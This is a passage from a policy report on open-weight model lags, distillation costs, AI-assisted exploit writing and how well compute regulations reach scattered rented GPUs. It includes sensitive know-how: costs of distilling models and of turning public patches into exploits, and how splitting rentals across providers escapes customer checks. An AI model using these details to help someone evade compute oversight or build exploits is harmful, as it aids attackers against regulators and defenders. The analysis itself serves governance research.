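| Hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning | Epoch AI | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 months |

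AISI's two rows suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed, but the October figure suggests it hasn't narrowed further. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The lag therefore jumps when a closed model makes a big advance and shrinks as other models catch up.

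The evidence on recent open models is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at exploits but far behind the leading US models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, but those results come from Z.ai's own tests.

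All of these lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones, so a lag of four months would be closer to eight. However, some private testers run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

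Measuring the lag in months can also hide differences in usefulness. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but had not fully caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

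### Why one lag is years and the other months

The leading open-weight models come from companies with large clusters, whose budgets are small only by comparison with the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. That gap is much smaller than the 1,000-fold gap facing a volunteer network.

The delay formula cannot be compared directly with these measured lags. It calculates how long a small developer needs to reach today's frontier, whereas a measured lag looks back to a time when frontier runs were smaller. If those runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then L years ago they were 5^L times smaller, and methods have improved by a factor of a^L since. A developer with G times less computing than today's frontier is therefore L years behind when (5a)^L = G, or:

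L = log G / log(5a)

For a tenfold gap, the formula gives a lag of ten months if methods improve threefold a year and six months if they improve 16-fold. The measured lags of three to ten months mostly fit the faster rate or are even shorter. For a 1,000-fold gap, the formula gives a lag of 1.6 to 2.6 years, and Covenant-72B lagged by more than that.

The computing used in the final training run explains only part of this contrast. Epoch AI estimates 5.8×10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2×10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, 12 and 9 times as many as for Covenant-72B. Six groups of 300 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days, and doing the same work in one cluster would cost about $14 million at the median rental price. A well-funded group could afford that but would have more trouble paying for the research beforehand, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments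 than for final runs.

The quality of that research can outweigh a large difference in training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026. Grok 4 had scored 147 six months earlier, using about 86 times as much training compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why a regulator should not infer a model's ability from its training compute.

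### Copying from closed models

Months-long lags also depend on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

Small lots of GPUs are much better suited to distilling a strong model than to pre-training one, because distillation can work with far less compute. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained this way scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1. Training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7×10²⁰ operations, or 530 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. A single server can do this in three days, for about $1,800 at the median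 price, not counting the cost of producing R1's answers.

Distilled models have weaknesses. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34% on the same test after the same training. Such models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Building broad reasoning ability still seems to require reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

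The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples for training another model. Companies with closed models could also lengthen the lag by offering their strongest models only to selected customers.

### What defenders do with the time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues made the same argument in 2023 and added that large companies can run better models and more copies of them.

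This strategy has had some success. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to help fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and the team's improved techniques for steering them. jyn's *a year to fix security* describes how two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, also helped other companies, governments and non-profits find and fix flaws before open-weight models could find them.

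A temporary lead can bring lasting protection in cybersecurity, because attackers can't exploit a flaw once a program has been updated to fix it. An attacker whose model arrives six months later finds fewer flaws left. But the lead is modest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the lagging models can.

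Releasing a fix also helps attackers until people install it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. AI weakens that precaution because it can turn fixes into exploits. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, the model built working exploits from 8 of them without human help. It did the same for 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

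Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost about $1,000, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for a day and a half at the median price. Defenders may therefore most need time to install updates, and better models do less to shorten that step.

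People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. In The Next Web, Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because large software companies have the staff to act quickly on a warning but many of their customers don't. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities from malicious users.

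Developers of open models can give defenders some time too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. According to Axios, Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws in well-maintained software, but much too short for everyone to install the fixes.

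### Harms that depend on a fixed level

The argument that the lag protects defenders is weaker when a harm depends on a fixed level of capability, as may be true of advice that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A better model then helps only if someone can use it to build a defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

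Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than Mozilla takes to update a browser. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people, which is hard to do within a lag of a few months. Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, work whichever model an attacker uses. The lag helps with these if governments and companies use it to put them in place, after which the defences don't depend on keeping a lead over attackers.

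It is unclear how close current models are to a dangerous level. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. If open-weight models were no more than a year behind in these subjects, they matched it by the end of 2025. But nobody seems to have published a measured lag for biology, and AISI says its results on hacking don't carry over to other abilities. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that answering questions is only part of the work.

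For someone with a small number of GPUs, what matters is how far the best model they can download lags the frontier, not how far the best model they could train does. That lag is now months, and it would grow only if companies stopped publishing their strongest weights. This could happen, as Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered over whether to publish its next models. But older weights would remain available, so any harm they already make possible would stay possible.

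Renting GPUs makes such a harm possible for people who could not manage it at home, but only for a limited time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If open-weight models reach the same level after about four months, people who rent a server can use that capability up to about eight months before they could run it at home.

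## Which rules can reach scattered capacity

Governments can intervene when a developer trains a model, when a customer rents GPUs, when a company exports chips, or once the chips are running. The table shows how far each kind of rule reaches people who use small lots of GPUs, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Scattered training | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Yes, if someone detects it | Only above a third of the original training compute | No |
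| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if someone detects it | Counts towards a model's total, but small changes by outsiders probably bring no duties | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No general US requirement | Partly, since each provider knows only its own share | Hardly, since most jobs are too small to notice | Partly, for large numbers of copies |
| US limits on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment | Only for companies based in China and certain other places, above about 750 H100s | Same limits | Same limits |
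| Registration of clusters | Proposed | Would show who owns the chips | Hardly, since one or two servers are exempt | Partly, for the same reason |
| Chip location checks | Bill before Congress; Nvidia requires them of some customers | Show where the chips are but not who rents them | Same | Same |

### Thresholds based on training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists the law's main duties as publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents, setting up internal governance and protecting whistleblowers.

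Neither count depends on where the chips are, so operations on a hundred rented servers in ten countries legally add up just as they would in one building. When many people develop a model together, the provider responsible under EU rules is usually whoever coordinates the group, though it can be the group itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. That works for a start-up that recruits volunteers, but it would be much harder to apply to a peer-to-peer network without a coordinator.

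A scattered training run reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with a less capable model than a cluster would, because the efficiency loss adds operations without improving the model. If scattering doubles the computing needed, the model at the threshold is only as good as one a cluster could train with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

No documented scattered run has come close to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or California's of 10²⁶. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. A single lot of 300 H100s would take 2.7 years to reach the EU threshold and 27 years to reach California's, so the thresholds matter only to someone who combines many lots. The $81 million example, with 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, would pass the EU threshold but reach only a third of California's. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a modelling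 study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that training over the internet could exceed all current thresholds at steeply rising cost. However, it extrapolates far beyond the scale at which anyone has tested the methods.

The difficulty is finding out that a run has happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A large company has employees, investors and customers who would notice a false report. Someone who rents GPUs to avoid the rules will not file a report, so a regulator would have to learn about the run from a cloud provider, an insider or an intelligence agency.

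The duties in the EU's AI Act also apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Someone who trained a model purely for their own secret use might therefore have no obligations under this part of the Act, however much computing they used.

Developers and regulators also have to agree on which compute to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU counts all compute a developer uses to improve a model before deployment, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. By that wording, compute from scattered machines that produce attempts for reinforcement learning should count, even though the machines are running inference.

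### Fine-tuning and inference mostly fall outside

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model can become its provider under EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, based on its guidelines.

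The examples from earlier sections bear this out:

- The tampering test by O'Brien and colleagues, at about 1/1,800 of the model's pre-training compute, would have had to be some 600 times larger to reach a third.
- OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with a million dollars for computing. At the median H100 price, that buys about 4.2×10²³ operations, or 7% of the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5.
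- A lot of 300 H100s would have to work on Kimi K2.5 for about six months to reach a third.

A modifier who does cross the line has fairly light duties, because the Commission limits them to documenting the modification.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law counts a model's initial training and all later fine-tuning or other modifications toward its total training compute. A developer therefore can't avoid the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by splitting one model's training into stages that each stay below it. But the duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of the model. Someone who downloads a model and adds a tiny fraction to its total would probably not fit that description. The strictest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

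An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed limit for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3×10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. The governor vetoed the bill, but the limit would not have reached small lots of GPUs anyway, because 300 H100s would need eight years to perform that many operations.

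Thresholds can miss the original developer as well. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even though it performs about as well as Grok 4, which is far above it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the automatic presumption does not apply. This matters a great deal for scattered capacity because the models that small lots of GPUs can put to use are capable open-weight models that took relatively little training compute.

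Inference doesn't count toward either threshold, because the model has already finished training. A 300-GPU lot could run thousands of agents for a year without bringing anyone closer to one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that a widely used system may eventually use several orders of magnitude more computing for inference than for training. To regulate inference directly, lawmakers would have to measure something else, such as how many GPUs a customer uses at once.

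### What a cloud provider can know

Banks have to find out who their customers are and who really owns the companies that open accounts. Similar "know your customer" rules for computing would require providers to verify a customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose before renting out large amounts of capacity.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. It also required providers to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general American requirement to check cloud customers seems to have replaced it. The reporting rule would have missed scattered capacity anyway, because reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format,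 and small lots joined over the internet have slower links.

Providers already collect much of the information that such checks would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the type and number of chips a customer uses, the hours they run, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Providers keep these records for billing and to catch fraud. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code.

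A provider could convert the EU threshold into chip-hours as follows:

1. An H100 running at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour.
2. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $24 million at the median price.
3. If the provider sets its warning at a tenth of the threshold, the warning comes after 700,000 H100-hours.
4. A customer with 300 H100s reaches that point after about 97 days.

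Chip-hours are only a rough measure of training compute. A customer whose chips run at 20% of peak speed needs twice as many hours for the same training as one whose chips run at 40%. A customer who only runs inference also accumulates chip-hours, although none of them count towards the threshold. The warning would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but it could not establish that anyone had trained a model.

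Compute structuring undermines this check because each provider has a record of only part of the workload. A provider that supplied a tenth of the chips would see a tenth of the chip-hours, and the customer would look like any other customer of moderate size. Small providers see the least, because they have too few GPUs to host more than a small part of a large run. When a customer rents through a broker, the owner of the hardware may not know who the customer is, but the broker can see what the customer rents from several owners. Brokers and marketplaces might therefore be better able to make this check than the small firms that list hardware with them.

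If providers shared records, someone could add up a customer's chip-hours across all of them. Kryś and colleagues, citing Egan and Heim, say that structuring will be difficult to detect without such sharing. Providers would also need verified identities and ownership records to tell when two accounts belonged to the same customer. Because providers compete, they would probably want a regulator or another neutral body to hold the combined records.

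Sharing records could also reveal when one customer was renting many lots for inference, even if no single provider found its share unusual. Running 100,000 agents, for example, would take about 24 lots of 300 GPUs. The combined records would still leave out GPUs that the customer owned and any provider in a country that did not take part.

### The American rule on rented chips

Export controls have long let the US government stop companies from selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. But Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explained in July that a Chinese company could generally still rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy, for example from a data centre in South-East Asia.

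The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the start date as 19 November 2026 and the comment deadline as 19 January 2027.

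Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data centre also needs permission to start providing such access after it has received the chips.

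The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the limit equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate of 750.

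A batch of 300 H100s is only 40% of the limit, but the rule adds small batches together in two ways. It combines the access of all the listed companies that use a data centre, so several modest rentals at one site can together exceed the limit. It also combines "linked data centers". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

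The second provision clearly covers one operator with several connected sites, but it is less clear whether it covers sites with different owners that are joined only by a customer's own software. It also applies only if the supplier knows about the prohibited use, and one provider would rarely know what a customer had rented from another. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key issues for comment, so BIS may clarify or change them.

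The rule covers more than a training threshold would, because it limits how much computing power customers can use at once, whether for training, fine-tuning or inference. BIS says it wants to keep these companies from both training and running advanced models. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content. But the rule applies only to certain customers, so an American or European criminal group could rent the same chips without being covered.

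The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such sales. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. IAPS, a policy institute, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

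Congress may stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions to do this, into the annual defence bill. The bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

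### Registering chips and checking where they are

A register would record who owns AI chips and where they keep them. The most far-reaching proposal comes from MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a requirement for owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A coalition led by the US and China would then monitor how these clusters were used.

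No government has adopted this. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which is a more limited step.

Sixteen H100s fill two servers, so MIRI's register would include most of the lots discussed here and nearly all the hardware needed for a large scattered run. It would leave out many smaller uses. Two servers can finish a 34 GPU-hour fine-tuning job in a little over two hours. Two H200 servers, which have the same computing power, could run 54 to 226 agents by the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.5. Lowering the limit further would extend the register to a single rented server and eventually to a powerful home computer.

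Registration by itself also doesn't show what a cluster is doing. Authorities could monitor its power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing. Authorities would hardly notice a small cluster this way, because it draws so little power.

Location checks address another problem, smuggling. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, also going into the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. It then announced that neocloud customers outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for government audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy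 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to some overseas cloud providers.

These checks could help keep a register accurate by showing when an owner had moved chips without reporting it. They do little about rentals, because a customer in another country can use the chips without moving them.

A meter inside each chip would be better suited to enforcing a FLOP threshold, since it could count operations wherever the chip was. H100s already have counters that record operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak protection against a determined adversary. It cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Someone would still have to work out which chips had contributed to the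 same model before adding up their counts.

### What wider coverage would cost

Verifying a customer costs about the same for a small rental as for a large one, so checks add proportionally more to the cost of small rentals. Suppose each check takes $200 of staff time. An eight-GPU server rents for about $650 a day at the median price, so the check would add almost a third to the cost of a one-day rental. It would add less than 0.01% to the cost of renting 300 H100s for 100 days, which is about $2.4 million. Large cloud companies can also automate the work, while a person who lists two graphics cards on a marketplace has no way to investigate who owns a foreign company.

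The November rule is an early example of this burden. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A small operator without a compliance department could find it hard to buy chips, even if it had no customers from the listed countries. Data centres that already serve those countries' companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

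A rule that reached small lots of GPUs would also affect researchers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists one advantage of high training thresholds as the fact that they don't affect universities, individual researchers or small companies. A rule covering small lots would lose much of that advantage. Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from compute governance partly for this reason.

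Loss of privacy is another drawback. Egan and Heim's proposal keeps providers out of customers' files, but the combined records would show how much computing every company or university used, and when. Competitors could learn a company's plans if the records leaked, and a government could misuse them to watch political opponents or journalists. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could let people train models on private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, without handing the data to a central company. Strict rules for scattered training would make such projects harder.

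Programs that detect AI training could raise many false alarms. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers have built programs that recognise training from a cluster's behaviour with 95% accuracy. If such a program wrongly flagged 5% of other workloads, a provider with 10,000 of them would have 500 false alarms to investigate. The 95% figure also comes from conditions in which no customers were trying to mislead the program, and accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. Even a perfect program would recognise only that someone was training a model, so it could not distinguish an evader's run from a university's. The same paper found no published measurement of false alarms for detection based on power use.

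These costs are easiest to justify for large totals. A warning at 700,000 H100-hours would affect only customers who spend more than $2 million, which leaves out nearly all students, hobbyists and small laboratories. It would still come well before a scattered run reached 10²⁵ FLOP, if somebody added up the records. Catching dangerous fine-tuning would require checking jobs that cost about $115, which would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary work of everyone else who rents a server for a day or two. The checks would also achieve little while people can download models that someone else has already altered.

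### Replacing thresholds or reinforcing them

Lawmakers could respond to these gaps by basing developers' duties on their size or the risks of their work instead of on training compute. Ball argued that regulators cannot keep a compute threshold in the right place as computing gets cheaper, and the case of Kimi K2.5 supports this. SB 53 partly takes size into account through its revenue threshold. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and would override only less strict state laws.

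Duties on developers could matter a lot for scattered capacity because they apply before a company publishes a model's weights. A safety test required at that stage affects everyone who might later run the model on a few rented GPUs. But these duties work only if lawmakers know who the developer is and have some power over it. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American or European rules apply to those companies only to the extent that they do business there. A small group that trained a model in secret would have no revenue for regulators to measure and no reason to identify itself.

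Rules about how AI is used avoid this difficulty, since they apply to anyone who causes harm, whatever model they use and however few GPUs they have. They are the only rules considered here that fully cover inference on one server. However, hacking a company or making a biological weapon is already illegal, and punishment afterwards does little about irreversible harm. The more useful rules of this kind act earlier, at a step the attacker cannot avoid, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

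Others would keep the thresholds and make evasion harder. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, financial investigation, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treats training compute as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and says a threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

The choice of rules depends on which danger seems greater. Nothing on the developer's side will reveal a secret training run, so registers, shared records and informants are the best tools available for detecting one. A register of small clusters adds little protection against misuse of published weights, because the training is over and many harmful uses need only hardware that the register exempts.

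Whistleblowers are probably most useful against large projects. A scattered run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $24 million in rentals alone and would need engineers, accountants and many suppliers, any of whom might report it. Two people who fine-tune a model over a weekend have no colleagues who could report them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The US Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who give credible information about illegal chip exports. When Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced the vote in May, the bill still needed to pass the House. Because the November rule treats some rentals as export violations, an employee of an overseas data centre who reported one might also qualify for a reward.
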